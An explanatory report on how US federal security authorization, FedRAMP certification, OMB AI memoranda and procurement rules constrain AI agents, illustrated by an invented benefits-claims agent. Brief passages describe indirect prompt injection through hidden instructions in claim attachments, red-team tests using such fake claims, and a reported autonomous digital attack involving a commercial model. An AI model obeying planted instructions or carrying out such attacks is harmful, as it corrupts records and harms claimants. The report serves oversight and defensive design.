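# How government procurement, security authorization and records rules limit AI agents

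## The rules an AI agent meets in a federal agency

Before a US federal agency can use an AI agent, officials must authorize the computer system it runs on, usually with the help of a separate security review of the underlying cloud service. They must also assess the intended use, agree terms with the supplier and keep records of the work. Congress and the executive branch wrote most of these requirements for ordinary software, contractors and paper files, but they also determine much of what an agent in government can access, what it may do and what records it leaves.

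### What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or code. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, acknowledges that no definition is universally agreed. It describes a cycle in which an agent collects data from its surroundings, evaluates the data and then takes an action. In GAO's example, a customer-service chatbot can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent can work through other software to process the return. An agent can therefore change a record or send an email by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake has an effect only when a person relies on it.

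Rule-based automation falls on the other side, above all robotic process automation (RPA), in which software repeats a fixed series of steps set by a person. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, has used such bots for years. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes an agency team that picks out routine, time-consuming processes and builds bots that run continuously to handle them. Working unattended does not make these bots agents, because they have no model that chooses the next step.

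Federal policy makes the same distinction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, set its main rules on agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as Memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes RPA and any other system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It includes systems with full, partial or no autonomy, with or without human oversight. The memorandum therefore covers a model that only suggests an order for files, but not a script that moves them all night without supervision.

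Products that combine AI with conventional software are harder to classify, because the requirements of M-25-21 apply to the functions that rely on AI and not to the whole information system around them. If a language model decides which of ten old scripts to run, the memorandum covers that decision, though it would not cover the scripts by themselves. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22), does not cover a "common commercial product" in which AI is embedded. That exclusion might apply to a word processor that gains an agent in an update.

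### How many agents federal agencies run

Nobody publishes a reliable count of AI agents in federal agencies. The closest substitute is the AI use case inventory, a yearly list in which civilian agencies describe each purpose for which they use AI or plan to. The 2025 edition, which OMB released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105% growth since the previous year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. They seem to use different totals for the previous year, since Global Government Forum counts from 1,757 entries and Brookings' percentages imply roughly 2,130.

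Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 largely because it began listing research and development projects, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings found that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage were pilots or had not reached deployment, and FedScoop reported that about 9% were retired. That leaves roughly three in ten in regular operation.

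An inventory entry does not necessarily represent an AI agent. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies state what problem a system is meant to solve, what it produces and whether it has a security authorization. No field covers which tools the system can call or what it may do unattended. OMB also lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, including finding and booking travel accommodation on AI-powered platforms, which is the kind of task an AI agent performs.

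Chatbots are more common than agents. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

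The largest figures for agents come from the Defense Department, which the inventory omits. Its GenAI.mil platform, open since December 2025, gives staff access to commercial AI models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported an official's statement that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Within a day, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another appearance by a senior official. Harper also cites an official count, from earlier in 2026, of 100,000 agents that staff had built to help with their jobs. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored and that promotes Google's agent-building tool, puts the number at more than half a million. Neither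 agent count separates agents that can alter a system of record from assistants that are little more than a chatbot with saved instructions.

A smaller count may better measure how many agents work without supervision. The Defense Logistics Agency already runs nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" autonomously, according to its chief information officer in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). Some of these could be older automation under a newer name, because the agency had more than 120 robotic process automation (RPA) bots and was developing about 40 a year, according to an older ExecutiveGov report. Among civilian agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs expects agents to relieve its staff of administrative work, but this is still a plan (FedTech, 2026). On this evidence, the Defense Department has many agents, though how capable they are is unclear,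 and other agencies either have few or record them poorly.

### Where the rules come from

An agency that wants to deploy an agent answers to rules of very different rank. The table gives them roughly in order of force.

| Source of the rule | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Records Act | Agencies, under every president, until Congress changes it |
| Executive order | Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government (2020) | Executive-branch agencies, until a president revokes it |
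| OMB circular or memorandum | M-25-21 on using AI | Agencies |
| NIST standard | Security controls for federal systems | Agencies, where a statute or OMB makes the standard mandatory |
| Acquisition regulation | Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | Contracting officers and the companies that sell to them |
| Contract clause | The General Services Administration's AI clause (2026) | The supplier that signs, and the agency as its customer |

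The AI inventory shows how one duty can rest on several of these ranks of rules. It began with Order 13960 in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, and Congress later wrote it into the Advancing American AI Act. OMB now sets the fields and deadlines, and its instructions for 2025 cite the statute, the order and M-25-21 as the basis for the duty. When President Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, and OMB replaced the memorandum implementing it. The inventory requirement survived, but OMB changed the test for riskier uses, which it had set by memorandum and could rewrite the same way.

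A president can use an executive order to push agencies to adopt AI, but not to exempt them from a statute. In September 2026 the president signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov, an AI-powered website (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). The security and records statutes still apply to that work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agents Standards Initiative in February 2026 to make agents more secure and better able to work with one another, according to FedTech. As with other NIST standards, any that result will be advisory until someone with the authority to do so requires agencies to follow them.

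The FAR's place in the table is approximate. It is listed below OMB's memoranda because it turns policy into purchasing procedure, but agencies issue it under statute and after public comment, and courts treat it as law. A memorandum is closer to an instruction from a superior. Agencies can also use a class deviation to depart from the acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts before any formal rulemaking. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, used a deviation to issue its AI clause around the start of October 2026. Such a clause binds companies that OMB could not bind directly by memorandum, because they agree to it to make the sale.

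The public can enforce almost none of these rules. Claimants who lose a benefit can usually appeal under the law that created it, and may be able to challenge the decision in court. But they ordinarily cannot win by showing that the agency skipped a step in an OMB memorandum, and executive orders routinely end with a disclaimer of any enforceable right. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer human review and appeal, where appropriate, for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, but it addresses that duty to agency heads, and OMB oversees it.

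### Five regimes and the idea of a de facto limit

Five sets of rules matter most for an AI agent. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and the policies that carry it out, a senior official must accept an information system's remaining security risk and sign an authorization to operate (ATO) before the system may run. FedRAMP, the government's security program for commercial cloud services, certifies those services, and agencies can rely on the certifications when they grant their own ATOs. OMB's AI memoranda add safeguards when an AI's output is a principal basis for a consequential decision, and also advise agencies on buying AI. The acquisition rules determine how an agency may buy an agent and which terms the contract must contain. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve evidence of their business, but under National Archives guidance, AI use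 does not automatically create a federal record (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

These rules are cumulative. M-25-21 does not supersede more general federal policies, and OMB tells agencies to keep complying with them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies 94 government-wide AI requirements across laws, orders and guidance, and 10 executive-branch groups with some oversight role. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that agencies and vendors have difficulty following AI guidance on top of the FAR, especially in working out when during a purchase to do the risk assessment.

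OMB wrote M-25-21, one of the newer rules, to speed AI adoption, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the officials in charge of AI at each agency become "change agents and AI advocates". But much of the difficulty in using AI comes from older law on security, purchasing and records.

That older law mostly acts as a de facto limit on agents, meaning a rule that does not regulate agents as such but determines whether one can be deployed, what it can access, which of its acts count as official, or what evidence remains afterwards. For example, FISMA has no chapter on agents, but an agent cannot run without an authorization to operate (ATO).

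These rules can limit an agent in three ways. Limits on capability remove a power. If the agent's account has no right to write to the payments database, the attempt fails, whatever the model's reasoning and whatever text a fraudster has planted in an application form. Limits on permission forbid the agent to use a power it still has. For example, the account can close a claim, but agency policy reserves that decision for an employee. Such a rule holds only as long as the agent follows its instructions or somebody catches the lapse. Limits on accountability determine who answers for an act and what others can inspect later. They don't block an act in advance, and they influence the agent only through the people who configure it and expect to face questions.

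Engineers can make it impossible for an agent to do what it isn't permitted to do, for instance by building the case software so that no claim closes until an employee has entered a decision. They can also remove the employee from the process and restrict the agent's access more tightly instead. Rudolf Rojas, an information technology and security manager at the Agriculture Department, argued for something like this at an event in October 2026. He said the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges, minimal role" and continuous monitoring of the networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favor of keeping humans involved.

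Narrow privileges keep an agent away from data and systems it doesn't need, but they don't prevent wrong actions that those privileges allow. Such actions may be the more common danger when an agent has power over people's claims.

### An invented benefits agent

A fictional case illustrates the differences. A federal benefits agency receives more claims than its staff can process, so it sets up an agent built on a commercial model in a vendor's cloud. The agent reads each claim and its attachments, then queries a database of earnings records and another of payments already made. If papers are missing, it emails the claimant to ask for them. It updates the case file as it goes, and it can close a claim.

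A chatbot given the same claim would summarize it, and the employee would do the rest. An RPA bot could send a standard letter whenever a field was empty, but it could not detect that a photographed payslip cuts off the employer's name and write to ask for a better picture. The agent can do this, but it needs access to the attachments, the mail system and the case file, and some freedom to decide what to do next.

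An agent's actions differ in their consequences. A database query exposes personal information but changes nothing. An email goes to a member of the public under the agency's name. An edit to the case file changes what employees will later treat as fact, and closing a claim can end a person's chance of being paid.

The agent might close a claim as abandoned because the claimant's reply went to a mailbox the agent cannot read. The claimant would then lose the benefit even though every access control worked and the agent followed its instructions. Unless an employee reviews closed claims, the agency may learn of the error only if the claimant complains.

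## Authorization to operate: the system, its boundary and the official who accepts the risk

The hypothetical benefits agent cannot read any claims until an official has authorized the system it runs on. FISMA makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's information and requires them to follow NIST standards. OMB's *Circular No. A-130*, revised in July 2016, adds general policy on security, privacy, records and purchasing, and its security appendix requires agencies to authorize each system.

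*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, quotes the Air Force's definition of an ATO, which closely follows OMB's. Under that definition, the official accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, given an agreed set of security controls, which are safeguards such as a limit on who can open a file. An ATO records that a particular official knew of the system's remaining weaknesses and decided to run it, but does not certify that the system is safe.

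Contractors can assess a system's security, but they cannot accept the risk for the agency, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A vendor can therefore supply evidence about its agent, but a government official has to sign the authorization. Carroll also notes that an ATO covers people and procedures as well as technology, and applies to a specific mission. If the benefits agency wanted to use the same agent to investigate fraud, it would need a separate authorization even if the code stayed the same.

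### From categorization to monitoring

NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF) sets out seven steps for reaching that decision and keeping it current. In the *prepare* step, the agency assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate. The system's owner and the authorizing official then *categorize* the system by how much harm a security failure could do. Next, they *select* controls, mostly from SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). This catalog contains more than 1,000 controls, and NIST expects agencies to choose among them and adapt them.

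Engineers *implement* the controls and describe them in a system security plan. For the benefits agent, the plan would list its accounts, what each account can read or change, which tools the agent can call and where its logs go. Assessors *assess* whether the controls work as described and report their findings. The official weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to *authorize* the system, usually with conditions and an expiry date. After that, the agency must *monitor* the controls and examine the effect of any change. In the Air Force, an ATO lasts until a major change, a new threat or the end of three years.

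The quality of the assessment varies widely. Carroll reports methods ranging from verbal authorization over the phone to paper reviews and physical audits. In Carroll's hypothetical program to field AI-enabled drones, the assessor has one or two weeks, is unfamiliar with AI systems, and asks for some documents that nobody can produce for an AI model.

### Rating the benefits agent

Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199) governs the *categorize* step. Agencies separately rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see the information), integrity (someone changes or destroys it without authorization) and availability (people cannot reach it when they need it). The rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. If a system holds several types of information, its rating for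 each of these three security objectives is the highest among those types. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system.

The table rates two versions of the invented system. One only reads claims and summarizes them for employees, and the other can also edit case files and close claims.

| Objective | Read-only assistant | Agent with write access |
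|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate | Moderate |
| Integrity | Low | High |
| Availability | Low | Moderate |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** |

Both versions handle payslips and earnings records, so a leak from either would do claimants serious harm. They differ most on integrity. If an intruder corrupts the assistant's summaries, an employee can still check them against the correct official file, but if the intruder corrupts the agent's edits, the agency will pay or refuse people based on a false record. If many claimants depend on the benefit for food and medicine, wrongful closures on a large scale could endanger lives, a harm that FIPS 199 rates as high. Availability also matters more for the agent, because the agency may no longer have enough staff to process claims without it.

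Write access does not always raise the overall rating. An official who considered mass closures serious but not catastrophic would rate integrity moderate. The system would then stay at moderate, the level its confidentiality rating had already set, even though the harm from a corrupted record had grown. Officials read the same guidance differently. Carroll describes military programs that cannot tell which of two impact levels applies to them and choose the stricter one to avoid an expensive change later.

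The FIPS 199 definition of a loss of integrity, *unauthorized* modification or destruction of information, also fits agents imperfectly. When the benefits agent closes a claim because the reply went to a mailbox it cannot read, it uses a valid account and permissions the agency gave it. The integrity rating may still be about right, since a wrongly closed claim does the same harm whoever caused it. But controls chosen to stop tampering will not necessarily catch the mistake.

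### Where the authorized system ends

Each ATO covers the components inside an authorization boundary, which excludes separately authorized systems that connect to them. For the benefits agent, the boundary might include the agent software, its accounts, its connections to the case files and its logs. The vendor's cloud service would have its own security review, which the agency could reuse. An agent makes the boundary harder to manage because it may cross the boundary many times during one claim.

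Suppose the agent checks claimants' addresses with a company's online service. The benefits agency's authorizing official must approve the connection and the kinds of data that may pass through it. If the company processes federal information on the agency's behalf, the service itself needs an authorization too, usually one that relies on a FedRAMP Certification. If the service only returns public information and receives nothing sensitive, the official may need to approve only the connection. But the agent writes its own queries, so a lookup that should contain a postcode might also contain a name and a diagnosis copied from an attachment. The agency can prevent this with software at the boundary that lets only the postcode through.

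**Sub-agents.** To handle a long claim, the agent might start five copies of itself, each to read one attachment. The official need not sign for each copy if they all run on components inside the boundary with rights that the security plan describes, because the official has in effect authorized the mechanism that creates them. The plan should therefore state how many sub-agents can run at once, which tools they can call and whether they can hold rights that the main agent lacks. It also needs to provide for logs, since a sub-agent may start and finish between inventories of the system's components. If a sub-agent runs on another vendor's model, data leaves the boundary, and the official must authorize that connection and the use of that service.

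The agent may need wage records from another department's database. The benefits agency's official authorizes the agent and its outgoing connection, but only the other department's official can accept the risk to that database. Both officials must approve their part of the exchange, normally under a written agreement between the agencies. If the agent instead runs on the other department's computers, it becomes part of that department's system, and that department's official must authorize it.

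As Carroll explains, FISMA assigns responsibility within agencies, not across them. An official at a second agency can reuse the first agency's assessment, which is called reciprocity, but can also refuse. The military already has this problem among its own services, where a shared system may need independent or joint authorizations. If the system handles compartmented intelligence, it also needs another authorization from the intelligence community.

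### Whether an advance description can cover an agent

All of this depends on a description that somebody writes before the agent starts work. A common argument holds that such a description cannot be adequate:

1. An ATO presumes a system that people can describe and whose functions they can predict.
2. An agent chooses its actions at run time.
3. The description that officials assess therefore leaves out much of what the agent will do.

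The authorization process gives the first premise some support. Assessors compare a system with its plan at one moment. Carroll reports that Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, complained that in an ATO "everything is like a snapshot in time". SP 800-53 also includes an optional control that requires a system to behave in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid input. The benefits agent, however, is useful partly because it can respond to a badly cropped payslip in a way that nobody documented.

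Few people dispute the second premise. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as able to plan, adapt and carry out tasks with limited human supervision. The benefits agent could handle two similar claims with different searches, emails and edits.

Defenders of the ATO can reply that it limits what a system can reach and was never meant to predict behavior. Agencies authorize office laptops without predicting what employees will type on them. Users of a claims database are also unpredictable, as is almost any general-purpose computer. NIST describes the RMF as technology neutral and applicable to any type of information system without modification. In their NIST webinar slides, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) likewise expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software.

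Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. Weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. The attack did not keep the models out of the service, whose approval concerned its security rather than the models' behavior.

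An official can authorize a system without a list of its future actions, so the reply defeats the first premise as it stands. But part of the problem remains, because the size of the risk the official accepts depends on how the system uses its access. With the laptop, the unpredictable part is an employee whom the agency has vetted and trained and can discipline, whereas with the agent it is a component of the system, which may repeat one misreading of a rule across thousands of claims overnight. Outsiders can also influence the agent by hiding instructions in a document, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Pillitteri and Vassilev list this attack among the risks of generative AI, along with the compromise of connected resources.

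How much the missing description matters therefore depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only draft emails for an employee to send, the official can understand the worst outcome without predicting what it will write. If it can close any claim and write to anyone, the official learns very little from reading in the plan that it "processes claims". A better plan would describe the most harm that the permissions allow. If the invented agency capped the agent at forty closures a day and made each one reversible for thirty days, for example, the official could work out what the worst day would look like.

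Even with the cap, the agency would not know how many of those forty closures were correct. To find out, it would have to test the agent on claims with known correct outcomes, and a review of security controls does not ordinarily include such a test.

### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

NIST plans to help officials apply the existing controls to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls and guidance that adapts a standard baseline to a particular technology or use. In it, Pillitteri and Vassilev propose to build an overlay by defining a use case, assessing its cybersecurity risks and tailoring controls to them. They would then look for gaps between the tailored controls and those an organization already has.

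This work has so far added nothing to SP 800-53 that an authorizing official could apply to agents. On October 20, 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. NIST changed the project's name that day because a September executive order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

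In January, NIST (2026) planned a series of five documents, the last of which would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems. It hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It also aimed to publish drafts of the first two, an overview and an overlay for predictive AI, by the end of June 2026, but the October page shows neither draft.

The use cases indicate what the agent volume should cover. The single-agent overlay is for tools such as enterprise copilots and coding assistants, according to DHInsights, and the multi-agent overlay is for groups of agents that coordinate on complex work. The benefits agent would fall under the single-agent overlay until it started sub-agents. The multi-agent overlay would then have to cover how agents pass instructions and permissions to one another, but NIST has not yet proposed controls for this.

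NIST's January outline for predictive AI suggests that the additions may be modest. NIST proposed adding explanatory discussion to all eleven of the outline's sample controls and a recommended value to one, but did not mark any of the requirements themselves for change. Under the guidance on least privilege, for instance, organizations would set minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for users. That would be useful for an agent, but mainly as an interpretation of a control that agencies already apply.

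Agencies will not have to use the overlays. In the January outline, NIST assumes a moderate-impact system, although it said it would revisit that assumption. If NIST keeps it, a benefits agency that rated its agent high-impact would have to work out more of the controls itself.

### How long an authorization takes

No reliable figure exists for how long the government takes to issue an ATO. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on the whole process or its stages, found none, and relied instead on government documents, congressional testimony, news reports and the accounts of people who work on authorizations. The time is hard to measure partly because program managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from when they receive a complete file.

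The longest time in Carroll's brief is 36 months, from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. Teams whose projects lasted over a year also blamed unclear or inaccessible instructions from the authorizing official.

Porchia and Finkenstadt give a somewhat shorter range. Graduate students interviewed 17 military and civilian staff of the Navy and Air Force in fall 2024, and the team used the interviews and a literature review to map the process. A typical authorization took 6 to 18 months, and some took 24. One phase, a series of 17 consecutive tasks in the Defense Department's compliance database, could last from a few weeks to more than six months.

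Both samples are small and nonrandom. The interviews and most of Carroll's examples also come from the military, so they are weak evidence about a civilian benefits agency. They still make it plausible that a new product will wait a year or more for its first ATO, and a vendor could replace the model behind an agent more than once in that time.

Neither study estimates what an ATO costs. Carroll says compliance takes up a significant part of some programs' budgets, and cites a GAO finding that agencies declined to sponsor new cloud services partly because they would have had to hire more staff or contractors.

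Carroll attributes the delays mostly to incentives. An authorizing official may be blamed for approving a system that attackers later breach, but usually faces no consequences for delay. Some officials are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. Program managers may spend months looking for an official with the right authority and enough time, which encourages "authorizing official shopping" for someone who seems to ask for less. An agent could then be reviewed by the official least likely to question its permissions.

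Reformers have tried to fix the process for more than a decade. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but agencies still carry it out inconsistently. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 directed the military to put software security criteria into its solicitations, and the act for fiscal 2025 directed military components to accept one another's security analysis. The Defense Department announced a new risk management construct in September 2025, too recently for Carroll to judge its results. In Carroll's view, most of these efforts sped up the later steps for programs that already had an ATO but did little for those seeking their first.

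Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 goes further by setting mandatory timelines, letting programs appeal when an authorization stalls and requiring written reasons for delays. Carroll considers it the only reform that directly changes what officials answer for. However, it applies to the military, so it would not help the benefits agency.

### Continuous authorization

The most developed remedy is continuous authorization, in which the official approves a team's process for building, testing and releasing software instead of approving each version. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, adopted this approach in 2018. Under Defense Department criteria from 2024, a system qualifies if its team monitors security controls continuously, actively defends against attacks and builds security checks into development.

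Porchia and Finkenstadt describe how US Transportation Command is moving to this approach. Once the command has approved a release process, a new version that meets the process's criteria needs no separate approval, and officials can follow vulnerabilities on a dashboard. Applications on the command's shared platform inherit about 80% of their security controls from the platform. An agent there would need a much smaller review, though the agency would still have to examine the agent's own permissions and tools.

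Continuous authorization suits the frequent updates that vendors make to agents. A new model version or revised instructions could pass through agreed tests without waiting months for a signature. But the agency first needs an initial ATO, and Carroll found that the military's continuous authorization reforms had not made one easier to get.

It also does less about choices the agent makes at run time. The benefits agent might start closing valid claims because claimants had begun to use a new form. The dashboard would not show this, because there would be no software release or vulnerability to report. To detect the problem, the official would need data on the agent's actions, such as how many claims it closed, which tools it called and how often employees reversed its decisions. The authorization could then set a threshold at which the agent stops until someone investigates. Porchia and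 Finkenstadt list a related problem for future research, namely how to maintain an ATO for a model that keeps learning.

Carroll proposes that once a system meets its most critical controls, continuous attacks by AI red teams should replace much of the remaining checklist. At the benefits agency, such a team could test the agent's behavior as well as its access by submitting fake claims with hidden instructions and seeing whether the agent followed them. Carroll acknowledges that staff might trust the results too readily, that the AI could be inaccurate and that the red teams would need safeguards to keep them from harming the systems they test. The agency's authorizing official would have to accept that risk as well.

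## What a FedRAMP Certification covers, and when a change calls for new review

The benefits agency's authorizing official cannot inspect the vendor's data centers or question its engineers, and neither can officials at the other agencies that buy the same service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists so that agencies can share one security review of a commercial cloud service. An agency that ran a model on its own servers would need an authorization to operate (ATO) for it but not a FedRAMP Certification.

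### From the 2022 act to the Consolidated Rules

FedRAMP began in 2011 as executive-branch policy, and Congress put it into statute with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. In July 2024, OMB issued Memorandum M-24-15, directing the program to speed up its reviews and agencies to bring their own policies into line. *Realizing the FedRAMP Authorization Act* (FedRAMP, 2026), published in January 2026, contains six final proposals for carrying out the act and the memorandum. One would require vendors to supply machine-readable security evidence. Another would let agencies quickly pilot low-risk services based on security assessments done for other purposes. The program issued the resulting Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June. They took effect on July 4, but vendors already in the program have until January 2027 or later to meet many of them.

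The rules also renamed the "FedRAMP authorization" a vendor receives to a "certification," the word Congress used when it defined the older term. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, many people inside and outside government had taken "authorization" to mean that the whole government accepted the risk of a service.

A vendor can currently seek one of two types of certification. Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog, relies mainly on documented plans, such as a description of how the vendor closes the accounts of departing staff. The other type, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes, so the vendor would be expected to show data on whether those accounts actually close. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

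Each certification also has a class. *FedRAMP Definitions* (FedRAMP, 2026) describes the classes as degrees of assurance, from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the former low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is a new entry level. Agencies should not authorize use of a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the vendor is seeking a higher class.

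The program dropped the old names because vendors and agencies were confusing the level of a cloud service with the impact level of an agency's system, which only the agency can set. For example, the invented agency rated its claim-closing agent as a high-impact system, and a vendor's Class C certification doesn't change that rating. The official has to decide whether the evidence behind Class C is enough for this use, whether the agency can add its own controls, or whether to look for a Class D service.

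Much of the evidence now comes as structured data instead of long Word documents. Vendors keep a "security decision record" of how they meet each requirement and what risk remains for customers, and agencies must have tools that can read the files. FedRAMP defines "deterministic telemetry" as factual, reproducible observations of a system's state or behavior, excluding anything a generative model produced. A log exported from the case-management software could qualify, but an agent's summary of the claims it handled overnight could not.

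A vendor also has continuing duties after certification and can lose the certification if it neglects them. Every quarter, it must send its agency customers a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists the report's contents, including major changes, security incidents, updated security advice and vulnerabilities the vendor has decided to accept. The vendor also hosts a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask about these items. Nothing on the list covers how often a model gives wrong answers or an agent takes wrong actions.

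### What the agency must still decide

FedRAMP divides the work according to who controls what. It certifies the cloud service, and the agency's authorizing official accepts the risk of using that service for a particular purpose, with particular information, settings and connections to other systems. An agency should issue an ATO for its own system, which includes the cloud service, and not for the service by itself.

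For the benefits agency, the vendor's package might show how the vendor encrypts stored claims and controls its administrators' access. It would not show whether the agency gave the agent a mailbox it doesn't need or write access to the payments database. Those are the agency's choices, and its own security plan has to describe them.

FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* recommends that an agency define its own needs before looking at vendors' packages. The agency first lists the planned features, data flows, connections and prohibited uses, then sets its impact level and picks its controls. When it compares services, it checks which features the certification covers. It should also find out whether it can turn off features it has not approved and send logs to its own monitoring software. These checks matter for agents because a vendor may sell a model, a web-search tool and an agent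 builder as one product while the certification covers only some of them.

The agency then configures the service and tests its own setup. The resulting ATO should identify the approved use, the required settings, any restrictions and the conditions for continued use. An official could use the ATO to cap the number of claims the agent may close or to keep it out of the payments database, since the certification contains no such limits.

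Before that, an agency may run a short pilot if its policy allows one and the information involved is public or otherwise of negligible impact. The benefits agency could test its agent on made-up claims this way, but not on real claims, because those contain payslips and diagnoses.

### The presumption of adequacy

Under the presumption of adequacy, an agency must treat the vendor's package as adequate evidence of the vendor's security work unless it has a reason to need more. This spares vendors from answering a different questionnaire for every customer and keeps agencies from repeating assessments that another part of government has already paid for.

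Alongside the presumption, *Agency Use of FedRAMP Certified Cloud Services* (FedRAMP, 2026) prohibits agencies from requiring information or materials beyond those FedRAMP requires, unless the head of the agency or an authorized delegate determines that there is a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask a vendor to clarify what is in the package.

An agency worried about how an AI agent behaves could probably use this exception, because FedRAMP has not defined "demonstrable need" and the agency only has to notify the program, not get its approval. Suppose the benefits agency asks for the vendor's tests of how often the agent obeys instructions hidden in an attachment. A claimant, or someone posing as one, can send the agency an attachment at any time, and an agent that obeyed hidden instructions in it could alter the case file. That is a security need in the ordinary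 sense, and the agency can use its own data flows to show it.

A request for the vendor's figures on how often the agent misreads a payslip is harder to justify, because the rule bars requests for additional "information or materials" without limiting them to security. One could argue that the rule does not cover questions about accuracy, since it appears under the heading "No Additional Security Requirements" and the presumption concerns the vendor's security work, which never included accuracy. A cautious official would still make the determination and send the notice.

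The exception is also limited because it lifts a prohibition on the agency but does not require the vendor to have the evidence or share it. The agency would need a contract term for that. A vendor's general test results might be of little use to the agency anyway, because the agent's error rate on real claims depends on the agency's forms, instructions and tools. The agency can test the agent with these itself, without needing permission.

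Officials have some reason not to demand evidence beyond the FedRAMP package. FedRAMP has no enforcement powers, but its *Federal Agencies* warns that OMB, inspectors general and GAO can audit agencies that do not follow its processes. Several audits have already faulted agencies for keeping older procedures or failing to adopt the new ones. Officials who demand extra evidence, rather than follow the default and accept the package as it stands, therefore have to document the reason.

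### The priority track for AI services

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of the queue, six days after the government's Chief Information Officers Council requested this in a letter. GSA linked the change to the president's AI Action Plan and said the faster 20x process would cut the wait from months to a few weeks. It also acknowledged that the effort would delay some of FedRAMP's other projects.

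To be eligible, a service had to provide "conversational AI engines" for routine and repeated use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025), in *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, then set five criteria:

- The service offers business features such as single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics.
- The vendor guarantees to keep each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
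- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want the service, or the council has recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts.
- The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The criteria do not mention agents or cover what a service can do through tools. A chat product could have qualified with its agent features included. The benefits agent does not fit the description because it works through a queue of claims and does not converse with federal workers. In 2025 FedRAMP's list of prioritized services started with one entry, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and the program said it would add others as they qualified.

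The track therefore gave priority to chat products and chose among them based on demand and readiness. That was a reasonable way to order a queue, but a product's place on the list is not evidence that anyone had examined its ability to take actions.

### Perplexity's certification

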